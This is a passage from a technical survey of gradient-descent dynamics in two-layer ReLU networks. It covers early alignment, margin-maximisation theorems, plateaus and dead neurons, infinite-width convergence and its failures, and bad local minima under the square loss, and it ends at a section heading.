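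If the neurons get both signs, the network now behaves like one with two neurons. For symmetric starting distributions and k neurons, this happens with probability 1 − 2^(−(k−1)), or 99.8% for ten neurons. When both signs occur, by the theorem, gradient flow converges in direction to the linear classifier with the widest margin if the starting scale is small enough. The theorem gives no explicit threshold for the scale.

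The same paper shows that the wide margin is fragile. One can add three points with label +1 to any separable data set so that gradient flow from small weights still learns a linear boundary, but with a smaller margin than the network could reach. One of the new points lies far out along w*, and the other two lie close to the boundary on either side of w*.

Early in training, the far point contributes most of the gradient. At that point, the leaky ReLU has slope 1 for a positive neuron that turns towards w* and slope α for a negative neuron that turns towards −w*. The negative neurons therefore grow exponentially at about α times the rate of the positive ones. With α = 0.1 and a starting length of 10⁻⁶, the negative neurons are still only about 4 × 10⁻⁶ long when the positive ones reach length 1. In the limit, the network computes ½σ(w*·x), a single leaky neuron, which classifies every point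 correctly because a leaky ReLU is negative for negative inputs.

### Two inputs at a small angle

On orthogonally separable data, the network classifies every training point correctly by the end of the first phase. Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, studied data on which the network still misclassifies some points at that stage, and followed gradient flow to zero loss.

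The data contain only two distinct inputs, the unit vectors x₊ with label +1 and x₋ with label −1, separated by a small angle Δ. The +1 point appears p times as often as the −1 point, and p cos Δ must exceed 1. The margin is sin(Δ/2). In the main example, p = 4 and Δ = π/15, or 12°, so the margin is 0.105.

The network has m ReLU neurons. Half of the output weights are fixed at κ₂/√m and half at −κ₂/√m. Training minimizes the average exponential loss and changes only the input weights. Each neuron's input weight vector starts in a random direction with length κ₁/√m, where κ₁ is much smaller than κ₂. The required width is of order ln(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability, and does not depend on p or Δ.

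It helps to split the loss into the part L₊ from the +1 points and the part L₋ from the −1 points. With the exponential loss, these are also the strengths with which the two classes push a neuron. At zero output and p = 4 they are 0.8 and 0.2. Training then goes through four phases, which differ in where the living neurons are active:

| Phase | Positive neurons active on | Negative neurons active on | Accuracy |
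|---|---|---|---|
| I, from the end of turning | x₊ and x₋ | x₋ | 80% |
| II | x₊ and x₋ | x₋ | 80%, then 100% |
| III | x₊ | x₋ | 100% |
| IV | x₊ | x₊ and x₋ | 100% |

In Phase I, training pushes a positive neuron that is active on both points in the direction 0.8x₊ − 0.2x₋. This vector has inner product 0.60 with x₊ and 0.58 with x₋, so the neuron stays active on both points and aligns with the vector. The −1 points push the neuron away from x₋, but the +1 points outnumber them and lie in almost the same direction.

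A negative neuron is pushed the opposite way. If it becomes inactive on x₋ first, only x₊ still acts on it, and it soon dies. If it becomes inactive on x₊ first, then x₋ pulls it back towards the data until it reaches the boundary w·x₊ = 0. It stays there because the stronger push from x₊ returns as soon as it crosses the boundary.

Wang and Ma prove that between 21% and 29% of all neurons survive as positive neurons and between 7.5% and 20.5% as negative ones. The rest, at least half of the network, die, and their weights stop changing. The survivors give positive outputs on both points, so the accuracy is p/(1 + p), or 80%.

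**Phase II.** The network now behaves almost like a constant, because its two inputs are nearly the same. Both outputs rise quickly to about ½ ln p = 0.69, the constant with the lowest loss. There L₊ and L₋ are both 0.4, and the pushes of the two classes on the positive neurons almost cancel. What remains separates the outputs f₊ and f₋ on the two points at a rate of about

rκ₂²Δ²L₋,

where r is the fraction of neurons that survived. The sum of the outputs stays near ln p, so f₋ reaches zero when f₊ reaches ln 4 = 1.39. Solving this equation for p = 4 gives a waiting time of about 5/(rκ₂²Δ²), which for κ₂ = 1 and Δ = π/15 is between 230 and 400 units of time. Wang and Ma ran gradient descent with 100 neurons, κ₁ = 0.1, κ₂ = 1 and a step size of 0.01. The accuracy stayed at 80% for 36,800 steps, or 368 units of time, and then rose to 100%.

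Their theorem gives the length of the plateau as order p/(κ₂²Δ²). Starting from smaller input weights does not shorten it. The measured times grow with p roughly as the theorem predicts:

| p | Steps until 100% accuracy | Steps until Phase IV |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36,800 | 61,400 |
| 6 | 61,400 | 89,200 |
| 8 | 95,700 | 134,000 |
| 10 | 139,600 | 197,200 |
| 12 | 176,100 | 276,800 |

With p = 4 and a smaller angle of 9°, the plateau lasted 72,500 steps, and at 6.75° it lasted 128,700.

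The loss keeps falling during the accuracy plateau, from about 0.8 to about 0.4 by the calculation above. Living neurons are active on the −1 points throughout, so these points are never dead. The plateau is therefore not a bad local minimum, though it can look like one from the accuracy alone.

**Phase III.** As f₋ becomes more negative, the positive neurons turn away from x₋, and within a short time they are all inactive on x₋. Each class then has its own neurons for a while, as on orthogonally separable data.

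In Phase IV, x₋ no longer affects the positive neurons, so L₊ falls faster than L₋. Once L₊ is below L₋ cos Δ, the gradient from x₊ is too weak to keep the negative neurons on the boundary w·x₊ = 0, and they all become active on x₊ at the same moment. After that, no activation pattern changes, and the loss falls to zero like 1/(κ₂²Δ²t).

The theorem requires κ₁/κ₂ to be at most of order Δ⁸, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 12°, ignoring the constant, but the experiment shows all four phases at a ratio of 0.1. The proof covers only two distinct inputs, but the phases also appeared when Wang and Ma replaced the repeated points with 12 distinct +1 points and three distinct −1 points, with random shifts in angle of up to Δ/4. The network then learned the −1 points one at a time, with accuracy plateaus at 12/15, 13/15 and 14/15.

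### What the margin theorems assume

Two general theorems about the end of training include zero loss among their conclusions. They cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all trained weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^H. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has H = 2 if both layers train and H = 1 if only the input weights do.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start from a moment at which the summed exponential loss S is below 1. Every point is then on the right side, since a single misclassified point contributes at least 1. From there, a short argument shows that gradient flow must reach zero loss. Write θ for the trained weights and qᵢ now for yᵢf(xᵢ). Homogeneity gives θ·∇qᵢ = Hqᵢ, and each qᵢ is at least ln(1/S), because no single loss exceeds the sum. Therefore

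θ·θ′ = H Σ qᵢ exp(−qᵢ) ≥ H S ln(1/S).

Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate ‖θ′‖², which is at least (θ·θ′)²/‖θ‖². Combining the two inequalities yields

−S′/(S ln(1/S)) ≥ H (θ·θ′)/‖θ‖².

The left side is the growth rate of the logarithm of ln(1/S), and the right side is H times the growth rate of ln‖θ‖. So the ratio

ln(1/S)/‖θ‖^H

never decreases. This ratio is a smoothed version of the normalised margin, the smallest qᵢ divided by ‖θ‖^H. Because it cannot fall, the weights cannot grow without the loss shrinking, and the rate at which S falls stays above a fixed multiple of S²(ln(1/S))^(2−2/H). The loss therefore goes to zero like 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/H)). That is 1/t when only the input weights train, as in Wang and Ma's Phase IV, and 1/(t ln t) when both layers do.

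The argument works only if S < 1 at the start, since otherwise ln(1/S) is not positive. For the logistic loss, the threshold is ln 2. A dead point contributes 1 to the exponential loss and ln 2 to the logistic loss, so neither sum can fall below its threshold while any point is dead. In the earlier example with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), one point never recovers, so the summed logistic loss falls towards ln 2 but never crosses it.

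For gradient flow without biases, the loss therefore tends to zero if and only if the run crosses the threshold at some finite time. The theorem does not show that a run will cross it. Lyu and Li assume the crossing, and so do Ji and Telgarsky (2020) in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, who note that some other analysis has to establish it.

The theorems also describe where the weights go. Lyu and Li study the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every point, which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. They prove that any direction the weights keep returning to satisfies this problem's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions that a minimum must meet. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the weights do settle on a single direction. This does not hold for every homogeneous function, since Lyu and Li built a smooth one on which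 gradient flow circles forever.

The KKT conditions guarantee the widest margin for a linear classifier but not for a network, because the network's margin problem is not convex. In Wang and Ma's example, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions but is not even a local optimum of the margin problem.

The limiting direction does not have the widest possible margin because of the dead neurons. Their weights stay finite while the others grow, so they are zero in the limiting direction. Suppose one dead negative neuron is given a small weight of length ε that is at right angles to x₊ and has a positive inner product with x₋. The output on x₋ falls by an amount proportional to ε, and the output on x₊ does not change. The other neurons can then shrink by an amount of order ε, while the revived neuron adds only ε²/2 to the objective. Gradient flow cannot make this improvement, since a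 dead neuron has no gradient. The limit also depends on the starting weights, through the ratio of living negative to living positive neurons. On orthogonally separable data, by contrast, every KKT direction has the widest possible margin, as *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* points out.

### Finite steps

Most of these results concern gradient flow. Lyu and Li also have a version for gradient descent, but it requires the network's output to be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. They list the extension to non-smooth networks as an open question.

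Nguyen and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, analyses of two-layer networks trained with large steps from the start assume linearly separable data. The one they describe in detail also assumes a smooth activation whose slope is bounded away from zero. Their own theorem, described earlier, covers two ReLU neurons with input weights w and −w, but the data are three points that are not linearly separable.

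In the good region |w| > |b|, the problem is a logistic regression whose data depend on the sign of the hidden bias b, because the middle point activates both neurons when b is positive and neither when b is negative. The paper has a guarantee for constant steps and two results about larger steps.

If the step size is κ|w| with κ ≤ ¼, the loss falls like 5/(2κt ln t), faster than with any constant step size. From some starting weights, a very large constant step size also brings the loss down after a spike, instead of leaving the network in the dead region. For example, starting from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and output bias −0.1 with a step size of 256, the summed loss rises from 1.94 to 96 after one step and falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ after two. The first step overshoots on the middle point, and the second corrects this by lowering the output bias by 256, which still leaves the outer points classified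 correctly.

The guarantee weakens when the two neurons have independent input weights. Even gradient flow can then leave the good region, and the proof covers only starting weights close to the widest-margin direction.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks of 16 ReLU neurons with a fixed step size on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, the pair that Brutzkus and colleagues used. The network fitted the data in 23 of 30 runs. The other seven runs ended with every hidden neuron inactive.

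## A very wide network that still gets stuck

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that if gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided that the starting neurons point in every direction. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, found three data points on which a ReLU network of any width stops at a positive loss if its starting weights are small. Their example is a regression task, but early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting linearly separable labels.

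### The guarantee for infinitely many neurons

Each of the m neurons starts with weights of size λ/√m, where λ stays fixed as m grows. The starting output is then of order λ² at any width, and the neurons have to move far to fit the data, so the theorem does not concern the kernel regime.

Take the square loss, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the shortfall on point i. Under gradient flow a neuron with output weight a and input weights w moves according to

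a′ = g(w) and w′ = a∇g(w), where g(w) = (1/n) Σ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ).

For a ReLU, w·∇g(w) = g(w), so a² + ‖w‖² changes at the rate 4a·g(w). If g is zero in every direction, no small new neuron can lower the loss. The loss is then at its minimum, because the output is a sum over neurons, which makes the loss convex as a function of the distribution of neurons. If g is not zero in some direction, small neurons near the best such direction grow exponentially when a has the same sign as g, so the weights cannot be converging. This argument fails if no neurons point near that direction, so the starting neurons must cover all directions and keep covering them.

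The neurons keep covering the sphere during training when nearby neurons receive nearly the same update. They then move like points on a rubber sheet wrapped around the sphere, which can stretch but cannot open a hole without tearing.

Chizat and Bach need the output to depend differentiably on the weights, so they cover the ReLU only after replacing each input weight by its signed square. Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, proved a version for ordinary ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, but it requires the data to be spread out smoothly, for example with a bounded density that decays fast enough, so it does not apply to any finite data set. In the proof, the sum of all squared weights grows more slowly than linearly in time, because every movement lowers the loss and the loss cannot fall below zero. If g converged to a non-zero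 limit, the sum would grow exponentially, so the only possible limit is zero.

Neither theorem shows that training converges, how wide the network must be, or how long training takes. Wojtowytsch proves that the loss reaches its minimum if and only if g converges to a single limit, under a further technical condition that holds for two-dimensional inputs and may fail in dimension eight and above. In a small experiment by Chizat and Bach, with targets from a teacher network of four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100. Petit and colleagues extended the guarantee to smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, and to attention layers with many heads, but they too assume convergence and a differentiable activation.

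### Three points that no width can fit

Boursier and Flammarion's data set has three points in the plane with real-valued targets. Each number in the data can lie anywhere in a small range set by a constant η < 1/6, so the failure does not depend on exact values.

| Point | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Target | Example with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | above −1, up to −1 + η | 1 to 1 + η | 1 to 1 + η | (−0.9, 1), target 1 |
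| x₂ | −η to η | 1 − η to 1 + η | above 0, up to η | (0, 1), target 0.1 |
| x₃ | 1 − η to just below 1 | 1 to 1 + η | 1 to 1 + η | (0.9, 1), target 1 |

If the second coordinate is always 1, it acts as a bias, and the data are three points on a line whose targets are high, low and high. Two ReLU neurons fit the example exactly, with input weights (1, 0.1) and (−10/9, 0) and both output weights equal to 1.

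The loss is ½(f(x) − y)², averaged over the points, and both layers are trained by gradient flow. The initial weights have size λ/√m, with |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ for every neuron, so no output weight changes sign during training. According to the theorem, if λ is below a threshold that does not depend on m, the weights converge to a network that reproduces the least-squares linear fit on the three points. In the example, that fit is 0.7 everywhere, so the loss converges to 0.09.

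### How the directions empty

While the output is near zero, each neuron turns as in the early alignment phase. All three targets are positive, and any two of the inputs have a positive inner product. A positive neuron that is active on one point therefore turns until it is active on all three, and then towards Σ yᵢxᵢ, which points straight up in the example. Measuring directions anticlockwise from the first axis gives four sectors:

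| Direction of the neuron | Active on | Share of positive neurons at the start | Positive neurons after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42° to 138° | all three points | 27% | all living ones, close to 90° |
| 138° to 222° | x₁, and x₂ below 180° | 23% | none |
| 222° to 318° | no point | 27% | the dead ones, which never moved |
| 318° to 42° | x₃, and x₂ above 0° | 23% | none |

Positive neurons that start close together on opposite sides of an edge of the dead sector move apart. One at 317° has zero gradient and never moves, while one at 319° is active on x₃ and turns away at about 0.45 radians per unit of time. Within six units of time, every positive neuron that isn't dead is active on all three points, regardless of the network's width.

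The aligned neurons now grow together. If |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ at the start, their joint output F is the same on all three points and follows F′ = 2F(0.7 − F), so it rises toward 0.7. At F = 0.7, the shortfalls rᵢ are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. Their contributions to the gradient for a neuron that is active on all three points cancel, because 0.3x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.3x₃ = 0.

A small positive neuron in either empty sector would still lower the loss. At 180°, for instance, it would be active on x₁ alone, where the output is too low. But nothing can move into those sectors:

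- The aligned neurons all receive the same push, which has shrunk to zero.
- The dead neurons receive no push.
- Negative neurons are useless, because g(w) is at least zero in every direction. Their output weights therefore move towards zero or stand still.

For general data in the allowed ranges, the aligned neurons also change direction as they grow, and most of Boursier and Flammarion's proof shows that they stay together and remain active on every point. They grow too quickly for the negative neurons to matter. In the last phase, the weights converge exponentially fast because the loss satisfies a PL*-type condition relative to the loss of the linear fit rather than zero.

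If every output weight starts strictly larger than the length of its input weights, the final point is a local minimum. If they are exactly equal at the start, some neurons can shrink to zero, which makes the final point a saddle. Training can therefore end at a saddle when the network has no neurons that could move it away from that point.

Here a wide network starts with plenty of useful neurons, but training moves them away. On orthogonal points, by contrast, a point is lost with probability 2^(−k) because no positive neuron happened to be active on it.

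### The experiments

In their main experiment, Boursier and Flammarion used inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125 with targets 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. These data lie outside the ranges of the theorem. They trained a network of 200,000 neurons with λ = 10⁻³ and |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, for up to two million steps of size 10⁻³. The network again converged to the least-squares line, which predicts about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 at the three inputs and has a loss of about 0.09.

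A second experiment used 40 random inputs between −1 and 1, with targets from a teacher network of eight neurons. The starting weights were ordinary Gaussians, without the condition |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. The network first behaved like a single neuron, then like four, and finally like five. It missed two small bumps in the target function, and no neurons remained in the narrow sectors that could produce them. Training can therefore get stuck even without the theorem's starting condition, which is unusual in practice. On the three points, however, training succeeds without that condition because some output weights change sign during alignment, which puts neurons back in the empty sectors.

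### What the infinite-width theorems assume

The example meets most of the theorems' conditions. The starting neurons cover all directions as m grows, the threshold for λ does not shrink with m, and the flow converges. The example falls outside the theorems only because it combines a kinked activation with a finite data set. With a ReLU and three points, turning a neuron by one degree can make the push on it jump from zero to full strength, whereas with a smooth activation or spread-out data the push would change only slightly.

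A leaky ReLU also has a kink, but it avoids this particular failure in an infinitely wide network. Positive neurons that a ReLU would leave dead turn upwards, and those that start almost exactly opposite to the target direction turn arbitrarily slowly. Some neurons are therefore always still turning, so no sector ever empties. A finite leaky ReLU network still fails if λ is small enough for its width. Boursier and Flammarion expect that a more intricate data set would make leaky ReLU networks fail at every width too.

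### Does it happen with linearly separable labels?

This is a regression problem, since the network must match three numerical targets. In a classification problem, the same inputs would all have the label +1, and the aligned neurons would classify them correctly and drive the hinge loss to zero. The final cancellation is also specific to regression, where an output can be too high. With the hinge loss and separable labels, training can get stuck only if a point becomes dead.

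Boursier and Flammarion left classification open, though they expected similar failures. Later papers address related questions but don't settle the separable case. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, study the smallest weights that achieve y·f(x) ≥ 1 on one-dimensional data. On the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1, they found plateaus of stationary points with costs of 11 and 7, where the best cost is 6. Adding a free linear term to the output removes these plateaus. But every network they compare already classifies all the points correctly, and the data are not linearly separable. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) shows that overly small starting weights can worsen a classifier's error on new data rather than its training loss.

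Early alignment can, however, make a point dead on separable data at every width. Take p = (1, 0) and q = (−2, 5) with label +1, and r = (0.5, −1) with label −1. The vector w* = (1, 1.5) separates them. Train both layers by gradient flow on the hinge loss, summed over the points, from small weights with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. Until some point reaches y·f(x) = 1, a positive neuron that is active on p turns towards one of three fixed vectors:

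| Direction of the neuron | Active on | Turns towards | Angle of that vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to 22° | p and r | (0.5, 1) | 63° |
| 22° to 27° | p, q and r | (−1.5, 6) | 104° |
| 27° to 90° | p and q | (−1, 5) | 101° |

In each row, the neuron turns anticlockwise into the next sector. A neuron in the last sector turns past 90° and becomes inactive on p. The slowest neuron takes about 2.6 units of time to do so. With λ = 10⁻⁷, the outputs are still too small at that time for any point to be solved, at any width.

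Once a positive neuron is inactive on p, it stays inactive, because only q and r can still move it and both lower its input on p (q·p = −2 and −r·p = −0.5). When all the positive neurons are inactive on p, only negative neurons can be active there, so f(p) is never positive, the hinge loss on p stays at 1 or more, and the average loss never falls below 1/3. Training with the logistic loss fails in the same way if the initial weights are small enough, because the loss derivative has almost the same size at every point while the output is near zero. The logistic loss on p then stays at ln 2 or more.

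### Failing to fit can improve predictions

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied what happens as the number of training points n grows. Their targets are a linear function of the input plus random noise. The directions that attract neurons depend on averages over the data, which settle near their expected values when there are many points. Under their assumptions, only two attracting directions remain, one for positive and one for negative neurons, compared with about 2ⁿ when the inputs are orthogonal.

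They prove that once n is of order d³ log d, where d is the input dimension, a network of any width trained from small weights converges to nearly the ordinary least-squares fit. The positive neurons fit the points on one side of a hyperplane and the negative neurons fit those on the other. The network does not fit the noise in the training targets, so its training loss stays positive, but its excess error on new data shrinks like d/n. A network that fitted the noise would keep a larger error. The proof requires that no input lie close to the hyperplane where the true function is zero, and Gaussian data violate this condition.

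The experiments used Gaussian inputs with d = 5 and a network of 10,000 neurons. Below about 3,000 training points, the network fitted all the training data, including the noise, and predicted new points much worse than least squares. Above that number, it no longer fitted all of the training data, and its test loss fell close to the noise level. The share of neurons whose cosine similarity with the least-squares direction exceeded 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31% at n = 500 to 91% at n = 5,000. The remaining 9% lowered the training loss slightly.

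Boursier and Flammarion call this number of points the optimization threshold. They saw similar behaviour with a more complex teacher, with GELU activations and with the Adam optimiser. GELU has no kink, which suggests that the ReLU kink is not the only possible cause at finite width. In 2024, Qiao and colleagues had proposed another cause for one-dimensional data, that solutions fitting every noisy point are unstable at finite step sizes. In Boursier and Flammarion's runs the failure persisted at arbitrarily small step sizes, so instability cannot be the whole explanation, though both effects may operate in larger networks.

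Small starting weights do not always have this effect. On nearly orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues' guarantee holds at any starting scale. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports a task in which a network is trained to match a teacher network. When the two had the same number of neurons, gradient flow often stopped at one of a few discrete loss levels. With one extra neuron in the trained network, nearly all of 1,000 random starts reached zero loss. The loss in this task is the error over the whole input distribution, whereas the three-point example uses a finite sample.

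## Bad local minima under the square loss

In 2018 Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie proved that a two-layer ReLU network with the square loss has bad local minima on almost every data set, including most linearly separable ones. Their theorem, in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, also covers the leaky ReLU. A leaky ReLU network without an output bias has no bad local minima on separable data under the hinge loss, but under the square loss it can have them even when every neuron is active on every point.

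### How errors cancel

Take the loss ½(f(x) − y)², averaged over n points with targets y = ±1. The downhill direction for the input weights of neuron j then has the inner product with w*

(v_j/n) Σᵢ (1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) · s_ij · yᵢ(w*·xᵢ),

where s_ij is the slope of neuron j on point i. With the hinge loss, the first factor is 1 on an unsolved point and 0 on a solved one. All the terms then have the same sign, and the separating-direction argument works. With the square loss, the first factor is negative wherever y·f(x) is above 1. A point that overshoots its target pushes each neuron away from the separating direction, and this push can cancel the pushes from points that still fall short. The failures that Brady and colleagues found in 1989, in networks without a hidden layer, have the same cause.

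Three points on a line are enough for an example. Let x = 1, 2 and 3 have the labels −1, +1 and +1, and give each neuron a bias, so that its input is (x, 1). The shortest separating vector is w* = (2, −3), which gives 2x − 3. The line with the smallest squared error is x − 5/3. Suppose the network computes this line with every neuron active on all three points, so that every s_ij is 1:

| x | Label | Output | 1 − y·f(x) | y(w*·x) | Contribution, square loss | Contribution, hinge loss |
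|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The square-loss contributions add up to 0, while the hinge-loss contributions add up to 2. At x = 3, the point furthest from the boundary, the output exceeds the target by 1/3, and this point's square-loss contribution exactly offsets those of the other two points. The square-loss contributions also cancel in every other direction, because the errors of a least-squares line sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by x. The weights are therefore a critical point of the square loss but not of the hinge loss.

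### A least-squares line as a local minimum

Two equal neurons with a large bias can produce this line:

f(x) = ½σ(x + 10) + ½σ(x + 10) − 35/3.

Their inputs on the three points are 11, 12 and 13. The squared errors are 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to 2/3. After any small change of the weights and biases, both neurons are still active on all three points, so the network's outputs there still lie on a line. No line has a squared error below 2/3, so the setting is a local minimum. It is spurious, because the same network can also compute

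−1 + 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x − 2),

which equals −1, 1 and 1 on the three points.

Yun and colleagues prove that bad local minima exist for any data set with distinct inputs and one numerical target per input, as long as no linear function fits the targets exactly. The network needs at least two hidden neurons, hidden biases and an output bias. The activation can have any two different slopes on its two sides, even 1.001 and 1. In their construction, one neuron computes the least-squares linear fit, with a bias large enough to keep it active on every data point, and the other neurons have output weights of zero. Rescaling the neurons' weights and biases gives infinitely many such minima.

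Their proof also has to construct better weights even when the network is too narrow to fit the data exactly. They sort the points by their fitted values and cut the list at a place where the errors of the points before the cut do not sum to zero. Two neurons with opposite input weights then reproduce the line, but with one part shifted up by a small γ and the other shifted down. In the example, a cut between x = 1 and x = 2 with γ = ¼ gives the outputs −11/12, 7/12 and 19/12, which lowers the squared error from 0.67 to 0.52.

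The network x − 5/3 classifies all three points correctly, so its training error is zero. Training error is zero whenever the squared errors sum to less than 1, because each misclassified point contributes at least 1. On other separable data sets, the square loss can have local minima that misclassify points. One example is the data set from the discussion of the 1989 results, with points −1, 0, 1 and 10 and labels −1, −1, +1 and +1. Its least-squares line misclassifies the point at x = 1. A network with two or more ReLU neurons has a local minimum that computes this line, with a squared error of about 2.13, when the biases are large enough to keep every neuron active on every point. Two neurons could fit all four points exactly with −1 + 2σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1).

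Like the plateaus of the hinge loss, these minima can be escaped along a path that never increases the loss. In the three-point example, the path first changes the output weights from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0, which leaves the function unchanged. The second neuron then no longer affects the output, so it can move from σ(x + 10) to σ(x − 2) without changing the loss. Its values on the three points are now 0, 0 and 1. Lowering its output weight from 0 to −1/3 corrects the output at x = 3 and reduces the squared error to 5/9. As with the hinge loss, gradient descent does not find this path.

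Training can end at a least-squares fit, as it did at every width on Boursier and Flammarion's regression data. For labels of ±1, Yun and colleagues prove that bad local minima exist but do not show how often training reaches them.

Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, bounds how far the loss must rise on the best path between two nearly optimal networks. The hidden weights have length at most 1, and the training objective penalizes the output weights. With d-dimensional inputs and m neurons, the barrier is at most a constant times m^(−1/(d+1)). At d = 10, halving this bound takes 2,048 times as many neurons. The theorem requires a loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, which excludes the square loss. Flat local minima can also exist when the barrier is low, so the theorem gives no guarantee for gradient descent.

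### Inputs on which errors cannot cancel

Cancellation requires the inputs to be linearly dependent. In the example, (1, 1) − 2·(2, 1) + (3, 1) = (0, 0), and the errors −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3 are in the same proportion, 1 : −2 : 1.

Suppose instead that the inputs are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are at most as many points as input coordinates. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ). At a critical point, every neuron with a non-zero output weight satisfies

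Σᵢ rᵢ s_ij xᵢ = 0,

and independence forces each product rᵢ s_ij to be zero. For a leaky ReLU, s_ij is at least α, so every error is zero. One neuron with a non-zero output weight is enough to rule out a bad critical point. For a ReLU, an error can remain only on a dead data point. The picture is then the same as under the hinge loss, although the proof does not use w*.

The theorem of Yun and colleagues does not apply to linearly independent inputs, because a linear function can fit any targets on them exactly. The nearly orthogonal inputs for which Dana and colleagues proved convergence are linearly independent. The 3,000 MNIST images in the experiment of Brutzkus and colleagues are linearly dependent, because they outnumber the 784 pixels in each image, so errors on different images can cancel in the gradient.

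### Smooth activations

The construction above uses the linear pieces of the ReLU, but networks with smooth activations can also have bad local minima. Yun and colleagues give one data set on which networks with sigmoid, tanh, arctan, ELU and several other activations all have one. The data are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with targets 0, 0 and 1, which two hidden neurons can fit exactly.

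For example, take two sigmoid neurons, each with input weights (−1, −1) and an output weight of 0.62. Their input is −1 on all three points, so the network outputs 1/3 on each, which is the least-squares fit. To lower the loss, the output at the midpoint (½, ½) has to rise relative to the average output at the two ends. A small change in the input weights changes a neuron's input at the midpoint by the average of the changes at the two ends, so to first order the midpoint output doesn't rise relative to the average output at the ends. The sigmoid also curves upwards at −1, which makes the output at the midpoint rise by less than the average of the ends. This increases the loss, so the setting is a local minimum.

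This data set is not linearly separable, since the point with the different target lies between the other two.

A year later, Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, extended the idea to networks of any width and depth. This is another version of the paper that reported the gap in Yu and Chen's proof, and it shows that their claim is false as well as unproved. The last hidden layer needs at least two neurons, and the activation needs a point where its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero, which the sigmoid, tanh and softplus have. If the number of points exceeds d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the input dimension, then for almost all inputs some choice of targets gives the loss a bad local minimum. Three points are enough in one dimension, but images with 784 pixels require more than 308,504 points, about five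 times the size of the MNIST training set.

In outline, Ding and colleagues choose weights for which a small change can move the outputs only along a constant, the input coordinates and the products of two coordinates. They then choose targets whose errors cancel along the constant and the coordinates, and for which the curvature terms can only raise the loss. With one-dimensional inputs and two points, errors that cancel along both the constant and x must be zero, so the method needs a third point. For one or two points, they prove that a broad class of activations has no bad minima. For example, the sigmoid has none with two points.

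Two of their other theorems depend less on a particular choice of targets. For a sigmoid network with one-dimensional inputs, more than five data points and at least as many neurons as points, the targets that produce bad local minima fill a region of positive volume. If the activation is linear on some interval, as the ReLU is, and every hidden layer is wider than the input, then a local minimum with positive loss exists for each set of targets that no linear function fits exactly. This minimum is spurious when the network can fit the data.

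Only the theorem about activations with linear pieces gives a result for linearly separable labels, because it applies to targets of ±1. The theorems about smooth activations leave open whether their bad targets are ever the labels of a separable data set.

### Teacher networks with Gaussian inputs

Another group of results replaces the finite data set with a distribution. The inputs x come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the targets come from a teacher network

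f*(x) = σ(t₁·x) + … + σ(t_k·x).

The student is a network of the same form with n neurons and trainable input weights. Its output weights are all 1, and neither network has biases. The loss is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over all inputs rather than a finite sample. Zero loss is possible whenever n is at least k.

The least-squares construction cannot occur here because each neuron is active on exactly half of all inputs. The teacher's output is never negative, so there is no class boundary to learn, and these results don't directly apply to separable labels. They do test the common hope that natural inputs and an exactly matching network would remove the bad minima.

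Safran and Shamir (2017) refuted this in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They proved that with orthonormal teacher vectors and n = k, spurious local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20, in any input dimension of at least k. The same holds for most teachers with random Gaussian vectors if the dimension is high enough.

They had no formula for the critical points, so they used gradient descent to find candidates. At each candidate, a computer verified with guaranteed precision that the gradient is almost zero, that the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is clearly positive, and that the third derivatives are bounded. By a Taylor expansion, the loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the candidate than at the candidate itself, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. Every candidate was within 0.000002 of a local minimum. For k below 6,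 gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

In early experiments on extra width, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 starts for each pair of sizes up to 20. With n = k, it often got stuck, and more often in larger networks. With n = k + 1, it got stuck much less often, though spurious minima provably still exist for several sizes. With n = k + 2, they found no spurious minima.

### Splitting a neuron

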